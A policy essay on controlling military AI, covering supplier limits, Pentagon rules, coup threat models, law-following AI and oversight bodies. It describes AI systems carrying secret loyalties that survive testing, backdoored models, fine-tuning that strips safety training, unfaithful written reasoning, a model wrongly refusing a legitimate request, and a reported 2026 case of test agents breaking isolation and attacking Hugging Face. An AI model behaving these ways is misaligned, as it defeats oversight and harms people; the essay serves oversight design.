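Supporters of military control worry that a private firm could interrupt a lawful operation. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that software for combining sensor data, assigning targets and coordinating drones "cannot sit inside a private company any more than the nuclear arsenal could", because a chief executive's decision might affect it. They want private firms to build this software and the government to control it.

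A supplier can endanger troops without meaning to. Suppose a ship's crew asks a model to identify an approaching missile boat, and the model refuses because the request mentions weapons. The crew could die because of an error in the model's training.

The opposite worry is that a commander could face no technical limit on what an AI system can be ordered to do. An intelligence agency that wanted to read the messages of millions of citizens would once have needed thousands of analysts, some of whom might have objected, but with an unrestricted model it would need very few.

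The Pentagon has chosen to remove its suppliers' limits. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Judge Lin had treated the Pentagon's testing of each new version as a protection against tampering, and a 30-day deadline leaves less time for that testing.

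Officials can often find out in advance what a supplier will not allow, and they can buy another model. But if someone misuses an unrestricted model on a classified network, the people who could object may not find out. That risk is a good reason to keep some limits outside the commander's control, though a company need not be the one to control them.

### The Pentagon's rules for itself

Without limits from suppliers, more depends on the Pentagon's own rules. The main one for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It permits autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. Designers must allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't stay within the time and area its commander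 intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, according to Breaking Defense. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has never defined the "appropriate levels" of human judgment that the directive requires. Bondar and Mande write that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although separate software increasingly chooses the targets.

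In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive and ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new rules may be secret.

Congress could make the requirement of human judgment harder to waive by writing it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the requirement in its draft of the annual defence bill. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by late October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

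The Pentagon has struggled to carry out its existing policies. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

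The office responsible for those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 steps in the office's plan were incomplete in April, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The Department of Homeland Security bans improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but a directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that such waivers would need no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

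### Soldiers who held back in South Korea

When rules fail, the people who receive an order may still refuse it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and the army banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency but requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly asks. Yoon sent soldiers and police to the Assembly building.

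Several officers slowed the operation without openly rebelling. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer in the command that controls Seoul's airspace, held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because no one had given him a reason for the flight. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned him and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak said he decided not to force a way into the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly.

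Lawmakers climbed over walls to get in, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about three and a half hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The episode doesn't show that soldiers can be relied on to refuse. Other commanders cooperated, and troops broke windows to enter the building. Some of the officers who described their reluctance were in legal danger, so they had reason to emphasise it. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers obeyed orders to crush protests in the city of Gwangju and killed well over a hundred people. The officers of 2024 had grown up in a country that later convicted the generals responsible.

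### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

Some of the most useful resistance in Seoul came from people doing routine jobs. If software had approved any flight on the president's authority, there would have been no 40-minute delay by Kim, and troops might have reached the Assembly before enough lawmakers arrived to vote. Automating such jobs could therefore reduce an army's capacity for dissent long before robots replace its infantry.

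The earlier calculation about objectors shows why. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 92%. Suppose copies of one model replace 42 of them, always decide alike, and together have the same 5% chance of objecting. Only nine independent decisions remain, so the chance of at least one objection falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If the model replaces all 50 people, the chance is 5%, however many copies are running. Real copies would differ somewhat, because they receive different information and their answers are partly random.

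A developer can also make a model much more likely to object than a person would be. A model that refused a clearly illegal order 99% of the time would be a better safeguard than the 50 people, but one trained always to obey would be no safeguard. A few people would decide in advance how the model was trained, possibly in secret, whereas in Seoul many officers decided for themselves that night.

Kwak also told lawmakers within days what Yoon had ordered. A model that refuses an order can report it only if someone has given it a way to do so, but it could keep an exact record. The defence minister who had helped Yoon plan the operation later claimed that he had wanted troops to remove *yowon* (agents) from the building, not *uiwon* (lawmakers). A recording would have shown which word was used, provided the people who gave the order couldn't erase it.

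### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned this concern into a wider argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, they reasoned, and advanced AI could end that dependence. They identified three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty:** an AI system openly obeys one leader or office, whatever the law or other authorities say.
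- **Secret loyalty:** an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, such as the chief executive of the company that built it.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy.

Military AI systems could become loyal to one person without anyone plotting it. Military officials might buy robots during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. The president, as the lawful commander-in-chief, could reasonably argue that the robots should obey presidential orders. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

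A laboratory executive whose AI systems do most of the research could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. A military buyer might test the final product thoroughly and find nothing, because the system had learned to pass the tests.

The three dangers reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to a superior model could use it to hide loyalties that weaker models can't detect. The model could also help them hack the army's robots or secretly build their own weapons. A plotter might not need the whole army, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out.

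In this argument, company executives are as much a danger as generals and presidents. Keeping a model out of military hands therefore wouldn't remove the risk, and a well-supervised military could sometimes protect a country from a laboratory.

### Which premises depend on future AI

The three researchers acknowledge that all three dangers require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and better than top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Both kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to use such systems widely. The most dangerous form of secret loyalty requires AI that can do most AI research, because today too many people would notice the work.

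Models with simple hidden triggers already exist. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Responding to such a trigger is much easier than planning a coup.

Fully robotic forces are still some way off. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, though they think Russia has come closest. In Ukraine, a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people. Robots also need fuel, repairs and ammunition, and the people who provide these could refuse. Davidson and his co-authors would reply that AI could eventually do this work too, and that a partly automated force might be enough.

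Using several suppliers would help protect against secret loyalty, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company. Both Hegseth's strategy and NSPM-11 favour competing suppliers. Competition offers less protection against singular loyalty, because the same customer can demand obedience from every supplier.

Another objection is that human soldiers carry out coups as well as prevent them. An army of machines that obeyed only the elected president would protect against a coup by generals, but it would not have helped in Seoul, where the president himself sent in the troops. Designers would have to choose which of these dangers to guard against unless they could make the machines obey something other than a person.

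Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The Pentagon plans to combine its drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

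A commander who buys and supplies drones does not necessarily direct them in battle, and today's drones still need large crews. The recommendation will matter more if the same headquarters later controls autonomous systems that can fight without those crews.

### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposed designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they serve. It used the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law out of loyalty. Fear of prison can deter a human official from committing a crime for a president, but it would not deter a model, so developers would have to build in a reluctance to break the law.

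They would also have to decide which laws the model should apply. A model that tried to apply every statute, regulation and treaty would constantly stall, because many rules are vague and some conflict. A short list would be easier to test, and could cover orders to stop a legislature from meeting, defy a court, interfere with an election or use force against unarmed civilians. But plotters would look for methods not on the list, such as cutting off a parliament's electricity.

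The hardest question is who interprets the law. Inside the US executive branch, opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settle legal disputes. In 2002 its lawyers advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, and the office withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive-branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law in their official work. An AI model that followed those interpretations would do little to restrain a president.

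If an AI model relied on its own reading of the law, its developers would gain influence over military decisions, which the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case. Courts are more legitimate interpreters, but South Korea's took four months to rule on Yoon's conduct. In NSPM-11, Trump defined the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", but he didn't say who decides whether an objective is lawful.

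A model could pause a doubtful order until someone outside the immediate chain of command confirmed it, so that it wouldn't have to resolve every dispute itself. An hour's delay would usually do little harm inside the country, for example when troops might be heading for a parliament. But missile defence can't wait a minute, so a system facing foreign forces might have to presume that its orders are lawful, as soldiers do. Plotters could exploit this difference by telling the model that the people in the parliament were foreign agents.

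The order to clear the Assembly would have been a fairly easy case for a model, because the constitution gave Yoon no power to prevent the vote. A model that knew who was in the building could have recognised this without judging whether the emergency was real. A dispute between two officials who both claim to be the lawful president would be much harder, and no design can resolve it if the law itself is unclear.

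Retraining could also remove a model's safeguards against breaking the law. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that runs its own model can watch for such attempts, but a military that holds the weights would have to police itself. In NSPM-11, Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. Officers need this ability to correct a faulty model, but a disloyal officer with the same access could use it to remove the model's refusals.

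## Which checks can work inside a secret programme

An officer who removes a model's refusals on a classified network will face consequences only if someone outside the chain of command can find out and act. The United States already has several kinds of watchdog for secret work, and their powers differ widely.

| Check | Information it receives | What it can order | Who can remove its head |
|---|---|---|---|
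| Inspector general | Agency records and staff complaints | Production of documents; otherwise it only recommends | The president |
| Pentagon test office | All test records and data; its observers can attend tests | Changes to test plans for major weapons, but not an end to a weapon | The president |
| Cleared congressional committee | Secret briefings, documents and testimony | Testimony and documents; Congress as a whole controls laws and money | The committee's own chamber |
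| Court | What the two sides file, unless the government claims secrecy | A halt to a programme, or disclosure | Only Congress, by impeachment |
| Outside technical reviewer | Whatever a contract or statute allows | Usually nothing | Depends on the body, but a customer can end a contract |
| Competing supplier | Its own work and what the customer shares | Nothing, though it can sue over a contract | Its owners, but the customer can stop buying |

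### Inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general after the Watergate scandal to serve as independent auditors inside government departments (The Washington Times, 2025). At the Pentagon, the defence secretary can legally block an inspector general's investigation that touches intelligence or operational plans if he thinks national security requires it, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. A secret AI project could easily fall under that exception.

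An inspector general can still be useful in a secret programme. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a classified review of the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects and found that some interrogators had used unauthorised methods. But the public could not read most of the review until 2009, and in 2007 the CIA's director ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's own office.

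Four days after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* counts 17 dismissals and reports that the dismissal emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. A 2022 law, passed in response to dismissals in Trump's first term, requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, but Trump gave neither. He told reporters that such dismissals were common. Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general in 1981, before this law existed, and later reappointed some.

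Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. She wrote that the legal limits on presidential dismissals were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law & Crime, and paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that the Court struck down the protections for that commission's members in 2026. In July, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for a ruling without a trial. By then the officials' main hope was back pay.

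Storch's old office continued to investigate senior officials. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had created a risk to American pilots by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. He had declined to be interviewed. The investigation began only after an official added a journalist to the chat by mistake and the journalist published what he saw. Inspectors general depend heavily on someone noticing a problem first, and few people could notice one in a compartmentalised project.

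### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, so the office is the nearest existing model for an independent tester of military AI. Congress created it in 1983 after several scandals, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the director access to all the department's records and data and the right to send observers to tests. A major weapon generally can't go into full production until the director reports on how it performed. The president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why, under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

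In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year.

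*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had more weapons to oversee, including some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because Hegseth's order had stopped work by the non-profit that managed the data. Cuts to secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee, so the director's legal right to the records was less useful in practice.

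The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the cuts don't explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing or ended. It adds that auditors found a greater risk of undetected faults but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Some former officials had expected the cuts to weaken the office's second opinions but perhaps not safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Others thought weapons might reach troops sooner, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. It is too early to say who was right, because a missed fault can take years to appear.

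By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also taken the office's annual reports off its public website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a plausible reason to be careful with new reports, but it does little to justify removing old ones, which any serious adversary could have copied years ago. The Biden administration had also tried to restrict the reports but gave up under public pressure, according to Lebanon 24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*.

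The office has recovered slightly. It had 45 posts by September 2025, and the defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued in their August letter that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. The auditors can't enforce it. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, reminded agencies in March that GAO's views are "not binding", according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

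### The Church Committee and its successors

For most of the early Cold War, a few senior members of Congress supervised the CIA informally, and some preferred not to know what it did. This changed after *The New York Times* reported in December 1974 that the agency had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate set up an investigation the next month under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

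The Church Committee had its own staff, the power to demand documents, and more than a year to investigate. It found that the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King Jr., partly by sending him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging suicide. It also found that the NSA and its predecessors had been obtaining millions of private telegrams from American companies since 1945. President Ford asked the committee not to publish its findings on CIA assassination plots, but it did. An inspector general, whom the president can dismiss, would have found it much harder to publish against the president's wishes.

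The Senate and the House then created permanent intelligence committees, whose members the president does not choose. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy already had similar independence. The new committees' main weakness is that the executive can limit the most sensitive briefings to a few leaders. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, was briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme but could not discuss it with his staff. In a handwritten letter, he told Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme. He locked a copy of the letter away. A legislator briefed on a secret AI model under the same rules would have the same difficulty evaluating it.

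The Senate committee oversaw the CIA much better when its staff could read the records themselves. From 2009 they reviewed more than six million pages on the agency's interrogation programme, and the committee published a long summary in 2014. While they worked, CIA employees secretly searched computer files the Senate staff were using. The CIA's director at first denied this, but apologised after the agency's inspector general confirmed it. The inspector general thus helped protect the committee's oversight.

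### The surveillance court

The Church Committee's findings also led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a secret court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the federal courts. They can refuse an application or demand changes, and the president can't dismiss them.

Critics have long complained that the court normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused about a dozen of the more than 33,000 applications it received. That figure makes the court look more passive than it was, because officials often revise an application after the court objects. Its presiding judge told Congress in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially.

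The court has had more trouble with officials who avoided or misinformed it. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the NSA intercept some communications without the court's approval, and the public found out four years later. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four applications, since they had no investigators of their own to check the FBI's claims.

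The last major reform of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court followed a leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the court had secretly allowed the agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Two years later Congress ended that programme, required the government to publish the court's most significant opinions, and provided for outside lawyers to challenge the government's position in important new cases. A comparable court for military AI would also need outside engineers, because a lawyer would struggle to spot a false description of a model.

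### Ordinary courts

Ordinary courts have the strongest powers of any of these bodies, but they can act only when somebody brings a case and shows harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. The programme's secrecy had made this nearly impossible to show.

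The government can also withhold evidence from a court by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The justices ruled without reading the report. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000, and it described poor maintenance and said little about the secret equipment on board. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that officials could honestly have feared revealing details of the aircraft. Judges examining an AI accident would similarly have to choose between reading technical secrets they may not understand and trusting officials who might have something to hide.

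### Outside reviewers and rival suppliers

Outside technical reviewers can check a secret programme if they have security clearances and their own source of support. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on secret projects since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' data on ageing plutonium and agreed that the cores of most warheads would last far longer than officials had assumed. This weakened the case for a large new factory.

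DARPA ended its support for JASON in 2002 after the group refused to admit members the agency had chosen, and the Pentagon let its main contract with JASON lapse in 2019. Each time, another part of the government took over as sponsor. A reviewer that depended entirely on the AI project it was reviewing would be much easier to silence.

A statute can give a reviewer firmer access. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, and the Energy Department must answer the board's recommendations but may reject them. In 2018 the department narrowed the board's access to sites and information by order, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal rights.

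Competing suppliers have a strong motive to find fault with one another. In 2016 Palantir, a data company, won a court ruling that the Army had not properly considered commercial products before seeking a new intelligence system. But Palantir could sue because it knew about the contract, and it wanted the Army's business. A supplier can't challenge a secret contract it has never heard of, and one that refuses a customer's demand may lose the work to a rival, as Anthropic did.

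### Secret systems that are also opaque

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI adds a new obstacle to supervising classified work. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing into the programme, and even insiders can't fully see how the model reaches its results. In a chapter the Miller Center excerpted as *Losing public law values*, she examines how this problem affects the people who are supposed to catch mistakes.

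Agency lawyers normally ask officials why they want to do something and check the reasons against the law. A lawyer can't question a model in the same way, and may not be able to find out whether a contractor trained it on data that the government would need a warrant to collect. Some influence over legal questions therefore moves to engineers with no legal training. Senior officials may also approve tools they don't understand. In interviews with the staff of a national AI commission, many officials freely admitted that they didn't know the basic concepts of AI.

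Blame also becomes harder to assign. After a secret drone strike kills civilians, the public may not know whether the military or the CIA was responsible. If an algorithm chose the target, the fault could also lie with whoever supplied the data, built the model or approved its use. Freedom of information law does not cover contractors' own files, which removes another way to find out who was responsible.

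Deeks relies mainly on older programmes because few failures of classified AI are public. Her best evidence is that the office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court, even though those tools were far easier to explain than a modern AI model.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals Forethought published in 2026, argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they reason in writing and leave records automatically. But this written reasoning isn't fully reliable. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An auditor can trust a secure log of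 what a system did more than the system's own explanation.

### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asked how the US government could make a single national project safer, without taking a position on whether it should start one. Drawing on expert interviews, she proposed seven features, most of which borrow from other fields.

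| Feature | Record elsewhere | What nobody has tried or shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reporting, and panels to resolve dissent | An urgent-warning system cut delivery to the White House from 9½ hours to under one in its first year; nuclear regulators use dissent panels | Agreed tests for which AI capabilities staff must report |
| Pauses that any technical employee can start | Toyota's production lines; stop-work rules in construction | Stopping a national AI project this way |
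| A civilian expert board with binding powers | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A board that approves each stage of a model's training and use |
| A special inspector general and a separate risk team | Special inspectors general for Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue | Reliable estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe |
| A division for foreign intelligence and crisis planning | Pentagon planning offices | Plans for a rival's AGI or a coup inside the project |
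| Research on verifying treaties | US–Soviet nuclear test monitoring in 1988 | Chips that enforce an AI agreement |
| Limits on AI that does AI research | Some company safety policies | A fixed limit on how far AI may speed up research |

The dissent panel is among the better-tested ideas. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for the objector, who could then stay anonymous. In a compartmentalised project, however, so few people might know the relevant facts that a manager could guess who had complained.

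Under her pause rule, any technical employee could halt a training run at once through a duty officer, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this and offers a weaker version, in which staff request a pause and a safety team decides quickly. NASA also told its staff that anyone could stop an operation, but this did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Junior employees probably won't dare to stop a run unless stopping is routine and little is lost by it, and neither would be true during a race with China.

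The board would have the most power. Congress would authorise it to approve or block each major step, and a supermajority would have to accept the technical team's evidence that the model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine it to technical safety, so that it wouldn't also decide how to use the AI against rivals. She wrote before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, which makes it much less certain that Congress can protect such a board from the president. A president who disliked its decisions might be able to replace members until the vote changed. A law could at least require the board to report every vote, with reasons, directly to Congress.

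Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems far more capable than today's. If the board applied her standard strictly, it would probably have to stop the project for long periods.

A special inspector general would bring expertise, but classification could still keep its findings from the public. The special inspector general for Afghanistan had reported for years on the size and condition of the Afghan forces before the US military classified some of those figures in 2015 and again in 2017.

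### Logs, alerts and expiry dates

Forethought's proposals cover government use of AI more broadly. Agencies would have to log how they use AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee, the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit secret uses, and national security whistleblowers could speak to Congress more easily. For a government-run AI project, Forethought suggests outside audits, a board representing several interests, guaranteed access for more than one company, and sunset clauses, which end a legal power unless Congress renews it.

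Logs can help auditors find misuse inside a secret programme. FBI staff can search messages that intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad, and the system records their searches. Justice Department auditors used those records to find more than 278,000 improper searches, according to a surveillance court opinion released in 2023. The FBI tightened its rules and software, and its searches for Americans' information fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The audits worked partly because the auditors belonged to a different organisation from the people they were checking. Logs of military AI use would not protect anyone if the unit being checked could edit them.

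Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The law behind the NSA's phone-records programme was about to expire in 2015, which gave reformers in Congress a deadline. But Congress has renewed other surveillance powers with few changes. An expired law also wouldn't erase a model, so the clause would have to specify who keeps the weights and who may still run them.

No government appears to have tried automatic alerts from a classified AI system to a body outside the executive branch. Someone would have to decide what counts as suspicious, and recipients would learn to ignore the alerts if too many were false. The logs would also attract spies. A trial on an ordinary administrative system would be a sensible start, because mistakes there would do less harm and outsiders could see the results.

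### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents shows how much outside reviewers can learn when a company cooperates. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

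On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR wrote in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. To reach these conclusions, it needed to see what the agents had done and written to one another. METR could publish its own view of the agents' motives but could not order OpenAI to change anything.

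A classified programme could grant much of this access. Reviewers with clearances could read the same records in a secure room and report to a congressional committee. Officials could also publish the number of agents, the safeguard that failed and the likely motive without explaining how the attack worked or how to build the model.

It would be harder to let reviewers publish conclusions that the programme's managers disliked, because the reviewers would have signed nondisclosure agreements and the government would decide which parts of their report were secret. Congress could set a deadline for an unclassified version and let reviewers appeal to someone outside the programme against any deletions. The test office's missing reports suggest that such a law would also need a penalty for ignoring it.

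Hugging Face's role would be the hardest part of this case to reproduce in a classified programme. The company announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A victim of a secret military model could also announce a break-in, but it might never learn who was responsible, and officials might refuse to tell it because doing so would reveal the model's capabilities.
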